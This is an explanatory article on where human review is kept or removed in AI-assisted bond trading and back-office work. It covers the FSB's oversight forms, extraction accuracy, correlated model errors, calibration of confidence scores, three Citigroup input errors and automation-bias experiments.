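# Human review of AI in financial trading and back-office operations: where it is kept and where it is being removed

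## How a trade is processed and where people check it

Human review in financial trading means a person checks a price, a record or a payment before the firm relies on it. Banks, brokers and asset managers do this at every stage of a trade, because a wrong digit in a large transaction is expensive. They now use generative AI, software that can produce text and other content, for some of the reading and comparing staff used to do. How much a human check contributes depends on when it happens in the trade and which errors it can catch at that point. An ordinary bond trade includes most of the points where people make these checks.

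### From a chat message to a settled bond

A trader at an asset manager wants to buy a corporate bond and messages a bank, "can you offer 10mm XYZ 5.4s of 31?" The trader is asking at what price the bank will sell bonds of the company XYZ with a face value of $10 million, which pay 5.4 per cent a year and mature in 2031. The message is semi-structured data, meaning that its format is recognisable but not fixed. A salesperson or trader in the bank's front office, the part of the firm that makes trading decisions, reads it and has to get the bond, the direction and the size right. Each is simple, but mistakes happen with all three. A large company may have dozens of bonds outstanding, "offer" means that the bank sells, and "m" means a thousand on some desks and a million on others, which is why traders write "mm" for a million.

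The trader replies with a quote of 99.25, meaning 99.25 per cent of face value, or $9,925,000. She checks it against recent prices and her own position. Her trading system compares the trade with limits on price, size and exposure to the client, and the head of the desk decides on anything above her authority. The error to catch at this stage is a wrong price. If she swaps two digits and types 92.95, the bank loses $630,000.

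Once the client accepts, the trader or an assistant books the trade. This produces a trade ticket, the bank's internal record of the trade. It lists the bond's identifier, the direction, amount and price, the client's account, and the trade and settlement dates. The middle office, which controls risk and compliance, compares the ticket with the chat and with the trader's reported position. Its staff look for sales entered as purchases, trades booked to the wrong fund when a client runs several, and trades that nobody entered.

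The back office confirms, settles and records trades, though its boundary with the middle office varies from firm to firm. It sends the client a confirmation that states the full terms, including accrued interest, which the buyer owes the seller for the time since the last coupon. With 60 days accrued on a 360-day year, the interest is $90,000, so the client owes $10,015,000. The client's operations staff compare the confirmation with their own record to find any disagreement over terms before money moves. Some pairs of firms use an electronic matching platform for this, and others email a PDF.

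For settlement, the back office sends an instruction to its custodian, a bank that holds securities for others, or to a central depository. The seller then delivers the bond in exchange for payment, normally one business day after the trade in the United States. Settlement staff check the account details and that the bank has the bonds to deliver. If someone must type an instruction by hand or change a client's account details, firms use maker-checker, a control under which one person enters the instruction or change and another must approve it. This catches misdirected payments and means that fraud requires two people.

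In the last step, reconciliation, staff compare the bank's cash and bond records with the custodian's statement and investigate each difference, or "break". A break can reveal a failed delivery, a trade the bank booked twice, or an unrecorded fee.

If a trade passes every automatic check, it can go from execution to settlement without manual work, which the industry calls straight-through processing. A trade or record that fails a check becomes an exception, and the firm holds it for investigation. Handling these exceptions is much of a back office's daily work. Suppose the client's system has the settlement date one day late, which makes its accrued interest $1,500 higher than the bank's. The totals don't match, so the matching software stops the trade. An analyst finds the agreed date in the traders' chat, writes to the client and gets the record corrected.

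### What fixed rules handle and what they miss

Software with fixed rules does well on standard electronic messages because the sender has already labelled each detail of the trade. In FIX, a message standard widely used in trading systems, field 54 holds the direction (1 for buy, 2 for sell), field 38 the quantity and field 44 the price. A programmer can write the comparison once, and it works for every counterparty that follows the standard.

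A chat message has no field 38 to hold the quantity. If the client in the example answers "done, but make it 8", a rule that takes the number before "mm" books 10 million instead of 8 million. The programmer can add a rule for "make it", but it won't catch the next client's "8 only pls". With PDFs, a template that reads the price from a certain place on the page works until the counterparty changes its layout. Firms can maintain hundreds of such templates and still need people to handle the documents that don't fit them.

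A large language model, the type of generative AI that processes text, can use the whole conversation to work out that the final size is 8 million and return the answer in a fixed format for the booking system, without anyone having to foresee the wording. But its errors are different. When a template finds no price in the expected place, it usually stops, and the document becomes an exception. A language model can return a plausible price that appears nowhere in the document, and the next system can't distinguish a wrong value from a right one by its format. Fixed rules are still useful for checking the model's output, for instance to test that the identifier exists and that the coupon belongs to that bond.

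AI agents can act on records as well as read them. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters. Its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describes agents as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and carry out complex goals made up of many tasks. In the settlement-date mismatch above, an agent could find the chat, compare the two records, decide which side is wrong, write to the client and correct the ticket. The firm decides whether the agent may take the last two steps by itself, and that decision matters far more than whether the agent can read a chat.

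Financial firms are already adopting AI, but unevenly. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026), a Reuters report, lists back-office functions among the current uses of agents. It cites a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52 per cent of financial-sector respondents said their firms were actively adopting them, with 29 per cent running pilots and 23 per cent at a later stage. These figures also cover uses such as fraud detection and customer service, so they do not show what share of trades involves an agent. The FSB says banks have been quick to adopt AI for document automation and internal controls but more cautious about using it for core front-office decisions. It also says market infrastructures, the organisations that clear and settle trades, are exploring AI for settlement and reconciliation.

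### Six forms of human oversight

The FSB's June draft lists six common forms of oversight and allows for others. Most of its examples come from insurance claims, customer chatbots and loan applications; only the kill switch has a trading example. Applied to a trading firm, the six forms look like this.

| Form | What people do | Example in trading or operations |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve every AI decision before it takes effect | A clerk approves each trade ticket that the AI drafts from a chat |
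| AI in the loop | Stay in control while AI monitors and alerts them | Software alerts an analyst when an unusual number of confirmations disagree on price |
| Human on the loop | Intervene periodically or only where necessary | The AI matches confirmations by itself, and an analyst takes the doubtful ones |
| Human in command | Decide how much autonomy the AI has and set its limits | The head of operations lets an agent close cash breaks below $500 and nothing else |
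| Kill switch | Halt or constrain the system | A supervisor stops a trading algorithm and cancels its open orders |
| Contestability | Hear appeals against an AI output and put errors right | A client disputes an AI-written confirmation, and a person re-examines the trade |

Human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command describe how closely people follow the AI's decisions. A kill switch or a right of appeal can be added to any of these, and AI in the loop gives the human monitor a tool. The six forms therefore don't make up a single scale, and one reconciliation system could reasonably have five of them. In the draft, systems are also expected to move between forms when performance measures trigger a change, and a kill switch can hand work back to people gradually instead of shutting everything down.

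The FSB says human-in-the-loop review suits cases where accuracy matters more than speed. A draft trade ticket is such a case because the bank has time to check it. Reviewing the ticket also resembles maker-checker, with the AI as maker, and the FSB proposes human approval or dual authorisation for agents' transactions above a certain value. But a checker helps only if she can reach her own view of the trade. If she sees the AI's ticket but not the chat behind it, she can confirm that the ticket is complete but cannot tell that the client changed 10 million to 8 million. The FSB's draft asks for overseers with enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and a checker who can't see the chat lacks the ability, however diligent she is.

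What the person approves also matters. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a case study from the draft in which people approve every rule before deployment, and classes it as the most hands-on of the six forms. That description fits the rules, but a person who approves a matching rule does not see the individual trades it later passes. A bank could therefore truthfully report a human in the loop even if nobody looks at any trade confirmations.

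The FSB published its final text on 15 October 2026. Human oversight is still the tenth of 12 voluntary practices, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the intensity of oversight still depends on the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports two changes for agents: firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and the FSB has dropped its advice to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". None of these outlets reports whether the final text keeps the list of six forms, so it is safest to cite the list as the June draft's.

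### Three changes that all go by "removing the human"

When a bank announces that it has taken people out of a process, it may mean any of three things. Suppose an AI system proposes how to resolve 1,000 cash breaks a day, and until now an analyst has approved each proposal.

The bank might have people review fewer items. Of 1,000 breaks, the AI could close 900 by itself and send analysts the 100 with the lowest confidence scores, which are meant to indicate how likely each proposal is to be correct. If 20 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong and 15 of those are among the 100, five errors go through even if the analysts make no mistakes, because no one reviews those five. Which errors analysts can catch therefore depends on how the system selects items for review.

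Shankar S, who responded to the FSB's consultation as an individual, objects that in the draft's example of human on the loop, a low confidence score from the AI is what calls the person in, so the system being overseen determines when oversight happens. He wants the FSB to add the criterion "whether the oversight is independent of the system it oversees". The bond trade shows why this is a good objection. Straight-through processing has long let most standard trades pass without human review, but it first compares records that two firms made separately, whereas a confidence score involves no second record. A bank can partly meet the objection by also having people check a random sample of the 900, and the FSB does suggest periodic spot-checks of generative AI outputs.

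People might instead review the AI's work after it acts. The AI closes all 1,000 breaks overnight, and analysts check them in the morning. They may still check every item in full, so counting reviewed items would not detect this change. But the bank can no longer stop an error before it takes effect, and the harm depends on whether the action can be reversed. An analyst can reverse a wrong entry in the bank's own ledger in minutes. She has until settlement, about a day, to fix a wrong trade ticket. Cash sent to the wrong account comes back only if the recipient or its bank cooperates. A wrong order that has executed in the market leaves the firm with a position it did not want, and the price may already have moved. This is one reason [limits on automated orders](#) apply before the order leaves the firm.

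The bank can also stop reviewing individual items. Managers set the $500 limit, watch the overall error rate and keep a way to stop the system, but nobody looks at a break unless someone complains. This approach is called human in command. The Asian Banker reports that the draft suggests it for agents because reviewing each decision does not scale. An agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and can err at any of them. According to the draft, another AI agent may have to help with the monitoring. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports Bank of England and FSB executives suggesting that keeping overall accountability is more important than reviewing each decision.

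Limits of this kind need to be kept up to date. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) cites the final text as saying that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A $500 limit is a modest permission for an agent that can only write to the ledger. If someone later connects the agent to the payment system, the risk is quite different even though the limit hasn't changed.

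Firms that remove human review also stop catching some problems that error rates don't measure. An analyst who reads breaks all day sometimes notices things nobody asked her to look for, such as a client whose account details have changed twice in a month. Lawyers writing on Mondaq make a more general point about a firm's culture, which Mihaela Nistor, chief risk officer of the New York Federal Reserve, calls "a backup system for judgement". They expect that backup to weaken as staff become more remote from decisions. They don't measure this effect, and doing so would be hard because few firms record the problems that someone happened to spot while doing something else.

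## How AI reads trade documents and which results go to a person

The wrong values a language model extracts look much like the right ones, so a bank that wants to release some records without human review needs a way to identify which records are probably wrong. In a typical system, software converts the document to text, a model extracts the trade details, fixed rules test them, and a score then determines whether the record goes to the booking system or to an analyst.

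Many firms are still building their processes for reading documents with AI. A-Team Insight's *Where Generative AI Belongs in the Institutional Data Stack* reports a poll at an industry webinar in which just over half of the audience were using AI to structure documents and other free text, but only 6 per cent had a complete process in place.

### From a PDF to a booked trade

Suppose the client in the bond trade emails its confirmation as a scanned PDF. Optical character recognition (OCR) converts the image to text, but it can read a 5 as an S or merge two columns of a table. A language model that receives this text can't detect these errors. According to *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), a paper on scoring extracted fields, a model can copy misread characters with high confidence because its confidence is about the text it produces, not the condition of the page. Some newer models read the page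 image directly, but they can also misread a blurred digit.

The model then looks for the fields that the booking system needs and converts them to a standard form: the parties, the security, the direction, the amount, the price, the dates and the settlement account. *GenAI on Wall Street* (Shen, 2025) compares two chat requests to a bank's sales desk. One client writes the size as "1500K" and the date as "9/30/2025", and the other writes "1.5mm" and "2025-09-30". The details also come in a different order, but a trader recognises almost instantly that both clients want the same option on three technology shares. Shen's structured version of the request also has a settlement field with the value "cash", which appears in neither message. A trader would probably assume cash settlement from market convention, but a reviewer can't check that value against what the client wrote.

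A common error at this step is putting a value from the document in the wrong field. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, lists confusing several dates in one document as a recurring error. A bond confirmation can have separate dates for the trade, settlement, last coupon and maturity.

One safeguard is to make the model quote its source. *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig, 2026) describes a system for Germany's central bank in which the model returns the value in standard form, the original wording, and a quotation with the surrounding text. Software can then search the document for the quoted words. This catches a price the model invented but not one it copied from the wrong line.

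Next, the system checks the values against fixed rules and reference data. An ISIN, the 12-character code that identifies a security, ends in a check digit that exposes most typing errors. Reference data can confirm the identifier and the coupon, and that the account belongs to the client. Arithmetic is a stronger test because it uses several numbers at once. In the example, the price of $9,925,000 and the interest of $90,000 must add up to the $10,015,000 on the confirmation. If the model reads 92.95 instead of 99.25, the total is wrong by $630,000 and the system stops the record.

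Some wrong values pass all of these checks. Companies often issue the same bond in two versions, one for large US investors and one for buyers abroad, each with its own ISIN but the same coupon and maturity. If the confirmation mentions both and the model picks the wrong one, the check digit is valid, the bond exists, the coupon matches and the total is correct. The bank finds out at settlement, when it tries to deliver a security the client didn't buy. Reference data can also be out of date. If a client switched accounts last week and the bank hasn't updated its file, the rules will accept the old account and reject the new one.

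Finally, the system releases the record or holds it. The bank has to decide whether one doubtful field should hold up the whole record. For a trade it normally should, because a ticket with 19 correct fields and a wrong account number still sends the money to the wrong place. For the same reason, the accuracy per field that vendors and researchers often report can be much higher than the accuracy of complete records.

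### What tests on financial documents have found

In *Benchmarking Generative AI for CSA Clause Extraction and CDM Representation* (2025), the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body, tested eight language models on 60 credit support annexes, the contracts that set out what collateral two derivatives counterparties must post to each other. Experts labelled the correct answers for five clauses by hand. Each model processed the agreements once with little more than the task and the output format, and once with added examples and explanations of how such clauses are usually worded.

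ISDA published the scores as charts. *Resource-Efficient LLM Application for Structured Transformation of Unstructured Financial Contracts* (Mridul and Seneviratne, 2025) lists them as numbers out of 100, with the two currency clauses combined.

| Clause | Eight models without added information | Eight models with added information |
|---|---|---|
| Base and eligible currency | 85–98 | 88–100 |
| Rounding | 88–98 | 95–100 |
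| Threshold | 40–88 | 82–92 |
| Minimum transfer amount | 30–38 | 70–93 |

The minimum transfer amount, the smallest sum of collateral worth moving, was the hardest clause. According to ISDA, models without the added information often confused it with the threshold, the exposure a party may have before it must post collateral. Suppose a bank's exposure to a client is $12 million, the threshold is $10 million and the minimum transfer amount is $500,000. The client owes $2 million in collateral, but if the model swaps the two amounts, the bank asks for $11.5 million. Both amounts are valid dollar figures from the contract, so a format check would not catch the error.

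Mridul and Seneviratne's system fills in a fixed template, so its output always has the correct format, but the values can still be wrong. With a smaller open model, it scored 58 on the minimum transfer amount without examples from other agreements and 79 with them. People can also miss a wrong value in a correctly formatted record. In the appendix to ISDA's paper, a sample clause rounds both the delivery amount and the return amount down to the nearest $10,000, but the machine-readable version next to it rounds the delivery amount up.

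ISDA gave the models clean text instead of PDFs, so its scores don't include OCR errors. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. ISDA concluded that human review "remains essential" whichever model a firm uses.

The German study tests a complete decision: whether a security qualifies as collateral when the Bundesbank lends to banks. The Bundesbank has to establish this from prospectuses, which can be hundreds of pages long. Hamotskyi and colleagues used a simplified version with six criteria, such as the currency and a fixed principal amount, all of which a security must meet. They tested two open models on 145 prospectuses that annotators had labelled by hand. The better model reached the right verdict 84 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for an earlier system that needed labelled training text. It accepted 82 per cent of the eligible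 securities. The researchers call its profile conservative, but about 9 per cent of the securities it accepted were ineligible.

They also warn that a verdict can be right for the wrong reason. If the model picks up another fixed sum from the prospectus instead of the principal amount, it will correctly find that the principal is fixed but record the wrong number. A bank that scores only the verdicts will miss the error, which may do damage later if another system uses the number.

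Accuracy also depends on how much the model has to extract and how the document presents it. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Financial Document Processing* (2026) cites earlier work in which models of GPT-4's generation got 85 to 92 per cent of fields right on clean US company filings but did much worse on complex tables. *Resolving the Missing Financial Data Crisis* (2026), which uses hand-labelled figures from US annual reports, finds that more complex passages need larger models. In *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and Kiela, 2026), no model produced a valid record when asked for a financial-reporting record with 369 fields. Software can reject an invalid record immediately, so this failure is at least easy to detect.

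A bond confirmation is shorter and more standardised than a prospectus or a collateral agreement. Models may well read it more accurately, but these tests can't show by how much.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

A bank can look for wrong values by giving the same document to several models and comparing their answers. Chainlink, a company that supplies data to blockchains, tried this with Swift, Euroclear, UBS and other firms on corporate actions such as dividends, share splits and bond redemptions. Chainlink's *Transforming Asset Servicing With AI, Oracles, and Blockchains* describes the first phase, in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each read the issuer's announcement. The system accepted a record only if all three outputs matched completely.

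The three models' answers matched on every bond event. On equities, 7.2 per cent of events failed to match, which Chainlink attributes to a Vodafone dividend that the models had to find in a 51-page earnings report full of tables and images. The system correctly flagged the dividend for manual review. But if that one failure accounts for the 7.2 per cent, the test covered only about 14 equity events, and the list of bond events has eight entries from four companies. The test is too small to show how often three models agree on a wrong answer.

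A second phase involved 24 institutions. Chainlink's *Establishing a Unified Standard for Asset Servicing* reports that the models agreed on 100 per cent of events, without giving the number of events, and that the records had "100% data accuracy". Institutions such as transfer agents and securities depositories could inspect and sign the extracted records, and others could fill in missing fields, so the accuracy figure doesn't show what the models would achieve by themselves. The models also supplied ISINs that the announcements didn't contain, which Chainlink says were accurate in all test cases. In general, however, three models that infer the same identifier may have learned the same mistake from similar training data, and nothing in the source document would show whether they had.

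Agreement between models is very strong evidence that a value is correct only if the models make their mistakes independently. If three models are each wrong on 2 per cent of fields and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on the same field about eight times in a million. But if half of each model's errors come from something all three face, such as a smudged digit or an ambiguous clause, and it leads them to the same wrong value, they will agree on a wrong value in 1 per cent of fields, more than a thousand times as often.

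*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of benchmark results and 71 on another, and found that two models often gave the same answer even when both were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models had more similar errors. A bank that switches to more accurate models will therefore have fewer errors, but comparing the models' answers may catch a smaller share of them.

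Taking a majority vote among models doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

Multiple-choice questions like these probably exaggerate how often models make the same mistake, because with few wrong answers to choose from, models can pick the same one by chance. A misread amount could be any number, but extraction errors often have a cause that leads to one particular wrong answer, such as giving the threshold instead of the minimum transfer amount. Without added information, five of the eight models in ISDA's test each scored 37 on the minimum transfer amount. They may not have failed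 on the same agreements, but the confusion ISDA describes makes it likely that many did, and a vote among them would probably have failed too.

Running one model several times is even less informative. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Singapore bank OCBC ran every document through each of two models five times. They found that agreement among the five answers was no better a guide than the confidence reported in a single answer. A model that systematically misreads a field returns the same wrong value every time. ISDA chose settings that make a model's output repeatable, but a repeatable answer can still be wrong.

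When two models disagree about a record, that is still a good reason to send it to a person, but their agreement is a much weaker reason to release it. A bank shouldn't treat a second model as the checker in maker-checker or as a substitute for the client's own record of the trade.

### Confidence scores and calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. Of the fields with a score of 98 per cent, 98 per cent should be correct. If only 90 per cent are, a bank that accepts these fields without human review lets through five times as many errors as it expects.

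A score can also be useful without being calibrated, as long as it ranks correct fields above wrong ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct field scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The confidence a model states when asked is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. *Beyond Logprobs* reports an AUROC of 0.692 for this measure, and Jin and colleagues measured 0.55 to 0.74. The probabilities a model assigns to each piece of text as it writes are also a weak guide, because they reflect how predictable the text is, and a misread account number can be as predictable as the right one.

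Jin and colleagues built a better score from evidence outside the model's answer. Their system tests whether the text is legible and matches a separate OCR reading, whether the value is where that field normally appears on similar pages, and whether it passes format checks, checksums and arithmetic. It also records whether a second model agrees. A statistical model trained on labelled examples combines these signals into one probability. The AUROC rose to between 0.91 and 0.997, and using both models together changed it by less than 0.01. An unfamiliar layout lowers the score, so a client's new template is more likely to go to a person.

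With this score, a bank could release 49 to 72 per cent of fields while keeping errors among them at or below 10 per cent, compared with at most 7 per cent of fields using the models' own confidence. But an error rate of 10 per cent is far too high for trades. If a record has 20 fields and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, 88 per cent of records will contain at least one error. The method is more useful to a trading firm than the percentages are, because the test documents were invoices and advertising orders.

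To choose a cut-off, a bank sets aside documents with known answers and finds the lowest score at which the released fields would meet its error target. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) identifies three ways this can go wrong. One is that information from the set-aside documents can leak into the score when the bank refits it, which makes the target unreliable. In the paper's tests, this produced an error rate of 12.7 per cent against a target of 10 per cent. Another is that many fields may have the same score, for instance because the model gives nearly everything 95 per cent, so the bank can only release all of them or none.

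Errors also cluster, because a bad scan tends to spoil several fields at once. The paper's figures imply that 10,000 labelled fields hold only as much information as 4,100 to 5,400 independent ones. A bank that ignores this will be too sure of its error rate. Calibration can also go out of date when the bank takes on new clients or switches models, so the bank has to repeat the test. In its draft, the FSB asks firms to evaluate performance in proportion to the materiality and risk of each use. For trade documents, that would justify labelling more examples of account numbers and amounts than of traders' names.

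### A worked example with 10,000 confirmations

In an illustrative example, a bank receives 10,000 confirmations a day with 20 fields each, and its model reads each field correctly 99.5 per cent of the time, with independent errors. The chance that all 20 fields are right is 0.995 to the power of 20, or about 90.5 per cent. About 954 records a day, or 9.5 per cent, therefore contain at least one error. The assumed accuracy of 99.5 per cent is generous, since only the simplest clauses in ISDA's test reached that level.

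The bank sends the 15 per cent of records with the lowest scores to its analysts. These 1,500 records include 80 per cent of the faulty ones, about 763. If the analysts catch 90 per cent of the faulty records they review, they miss 76. Another 191 never reach them, so about 267 faulty records go through. If the analysts catch only 60 per cent, the total rises to about 496.

The table shows how many faulty records go through each day for different combinations. In the first row, the bank picks the 1,500 records at random instead of using the score.

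| Share of faulty records in the review queue | 60% detection | 90% detection | 100% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (random selection) | 868 | 825 | 811 |
| 80% | 496 | 267 | 191 |
| 95% | 410 | 138 | 48 |

If records are selected for review at random, even analysts who catch every error they see leave 811 faulty records, so a good score is essential. The benefit of a better score also depends on how many errors analysts catch. Improving the score so that 95 per cent of faulty records reach the queue removes 129 more errors if analysts catch 90 per cent of those they see, but only 86 more if they catch 60 per cent.

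Errors in real documents aren't independent. The model gets about 1,000 fields wrong each day, but if these errors come in pairs on the same record, only about 500 records are faulty. A single cause can also affect many records at once. If a large client changes its layout and the model starts to read the trade date as the settlement date, every confirmation from that client that morning will have the same error. A daily average is a poor guide to such a day, so it helps to track error rates for each client and each field.

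### When a review is worth its cost

Jin and colleagues write that in most financial institutions, manual checking is still the largest part of the cost of processing a document. Reviewing a fixed 15 per cent of records is a crude way to spend that money, because a $500 fee and a $10 million bond count the same. A better rule compares the cost of each review with the loss it is likely to prevent. The bank should review a record when

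probability of an error × detection rate × loss from the error > cost of the review.

Suppose the probability of an error is 2 per cent, analysts catch 90 per cent of errors and a review costs $5. The review pays for itself if the error would cost more than $5 ÷ (0.02 × 0.9), or about $278. If analysts catch only 60 per cent, the figure rises to about $417. The bank should use the loss it would expect after its later controls. A wrong settlement date that the client's matching system will probably catch the next day costs much less than one that no later check will catch.

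The rule works only if the estimated probability of error is calibrated. If the system estimates a 0.1 per cent chance of error when the true chance is 2 per cent, the break-even loss rises from $278 to about $5,556. The bank then skips review whenever the potential loss falls between those two amounts, although each of those reviews would have been worth the money.

To find out whether the model's scores are calibrated, the bank has to check records it would otherwise release. Analysts who see only low-scoring records learn nothing about the errors among high-scoring ones. In the example, the bank releases 8,500 records a day without review, and 191 of them, or 2.2 per cent, are faulty. If analysts check a random 200 of these a day, after five days they have a sample of 1,000, enough to estimate the error rate to within about one percentage point. They should work from the original document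 before seeing the model's answer. If they catch only 60 per cent of the errors in the sample, the bank will measure an error rate of 1.3 per cent instead of 2.2 and may loosen its cut-off when it should tighten it.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare errors. If one released record in 100,000 has a wrong digit in a very large amount, a sample of 1,000 a week will find such a case about once every two years. The routing rule is also hard to apply to rare errors. For the mistyped bond price that would cost $630,000, a $5 review that catches 90 per cent of errors pays for itself unless the probability of an error is below about nine in a million. A bank would have to check about 340,000 comparable records and find no errors to show with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is that low. Few banks will have that evidence for any one kind of document, so a score of 99.99 per cent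 shouldn't be enough to release a record with this much at stake.

Using averages makes this worse. If a bank assumes an average loss of $200 for every record and an error probability of 2 per cent, under the rule it would review none of them, not even the few that could cost hundreds of thousands. Expected loss is also the same for one loss of $10 million as for 10,000 losses of $1,000, though the single loss might threaten a small broker and the others wouldn't.

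Large amounts therefore need their own trigger, which sends a record to a person whatever its score. Actions that the bank can't easily reverse, such as a payment to an account it has never used before, also need one. In that case the score may not measure the relevant risk. A forged confirmation can be legible, so a model may read the fraudster's account number correctly and give it a high score.

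## How often human reviewers catch errors

Having a person review a large payment protects a bank only if the reviewer notices when the payment is wrong. The detection rates of 60 and 90 per cent in the example with 10,000 confirmations were assumptions, and banks rarely publish measured rates. Most of the public evidence comes from detailed accounts of errors that reviewers missed and from experiments in which the researchers know which answers are wrong.

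### Three errors at Citigroup

Courts, regulators and journalists have documented three large errors at the US bank Citigroup in unusual detail. In each case, someone made a wrong entry in ordinary software, and at least one person then had a chance to stop it. None of the errors involved generative AI.

In August 2020 Citibank was the administrative agent for a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, so it passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. It meant to send them about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent the outstanding principal, for a total of about $900 million. According to the trial court's February 2021 opinion, Citibank's loan software could make this interest payment only if staff entered it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan and then diverted the principal to an internal account. To divert it, they had to enter the internal account in three fields,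 labelled "front", "fund" and "principal". The person who entered the payment filled in only the "principal" field.

Citi required a second person to check the payment and a third to approve it. Both passed the entry because they also believed that the "principal" field was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank, but the warning didn't include the amount, and the staff expected the interest to leave anyway. Reviewers who misunderstand the software in the same way will agree on a wrong entry, just as language models that make the same mistakes will agree on a wrong answer.

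Citibank could not recover the money quickly. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but others refused to return more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). The trial court let them keep it. National Law Review's *Second Circuit Rules in Favor of Citibank in Accidental $500m Transfer* (2022) reports that an appeals court vacated that ruling on 8 September 2022.

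The second error happened in London on 2 May 2022. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined Citi's London broker for it. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units. Each unit cost about $7,684, so the trader created a basket worth $444 billion.

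The trader did check the value before going on. But a data feed was down, and the system had replaced the missing index price with −1, so the field that should have shown $444 billion showed −58,000,000. This matched the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen had the correct value, but the trader didn't look at them.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that 65 of the 711 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and the rest were soft. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling down. One of them concerned the total size of the basket, but it was at the bottom of the list and gave no amount because the price data was missing. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation box that correctly showed the value of the remaining basket as about $196 billion,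 more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

| What happened to the orders | Number of stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader loaded the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped them before the trading system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading system started them, then suspended them | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders stayed live until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

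Staff who monitored trading also missed the error. The team that usually watched these orders was on leave, and the team covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. Its members were calling other desks and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. A separate monitoring team, whose software filtered out most of the alerts, raised the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

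The trader found the mistake at 09:07, while checking on a separate risk screen that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade. The screen showed a short position of $800 million, which was growing quickly, instead of a long position of $1.075 billion. By the time the trader cancelled the order at 09:10, Citi had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. Its equivalent desk in New York had a hard limit on the total value of a basket, and the FCA concluded that such a limit in London would have cancelled the whole order.

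In April 2024 Citi credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. According to the Financial Times report *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025), a sanctions filter had stopped four payments to an escrow account in Brazil. The bank cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system, so the technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee had to delete but didn't. A second official assigned to check the transaction also missed the zeros.

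A third employee noticed a problem with Citi's account balances 90 minutes after the $81 trillion payment posted, and the bank reversed the payment several hours later. No money left Citi. The bank confirmed an "inputting error between two Citi ledger accounts" and said its controls would have stopped any money from leaving. The other details come from an internal account and unnamed sources, and CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account* and Fortune (2025) both rely on the Financial Times for them. No client could be due $81 trillion, so a fixed limit at almost any level would have caught the error that the first two employees missed.

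In London and in the $81 trillion case, the people who missed the error had looked at the entry, while those who found it were looking at the resulting position or balance. A bank can apply this to reviews of AI output, for example by showing the approver the client's projected balance as well as the payment form. But they found both errors only after the transactions had gone through. Citi could reverse the $81 trillion because it was an internal transfer, whereas in London it had already sold the shares.

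These cases don't show how often reviewers fail, because the typing errors that checkers correct don't make the news. Gandel and Franklin also report that Citi had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, and 13 the year before. In each, the bank processed the wrong amount but was able to recover the money. Banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so nobody can compare Citi's numbers with those of other banks or with the number of errors that reviewers stopped.

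### What experiments on automation bias have found

Experiments can measure how often reviewers catch errors because the researchers plant the wrong answers or know the right ones. Many study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without sufficient checking. The experiments below come from medicine, the military, criminal justice and annotation work. Checking a trade confirmation is a different task from examining a tissue sample, so the percentages are a rough guide at best to how often back-office reviewers would catch errors.

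The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. The first finding applies directly to back offices. If a bank lets an analyst approve a ticket with one click but requires a form to reject it, approving a mistake takes less effort than rejecting it.

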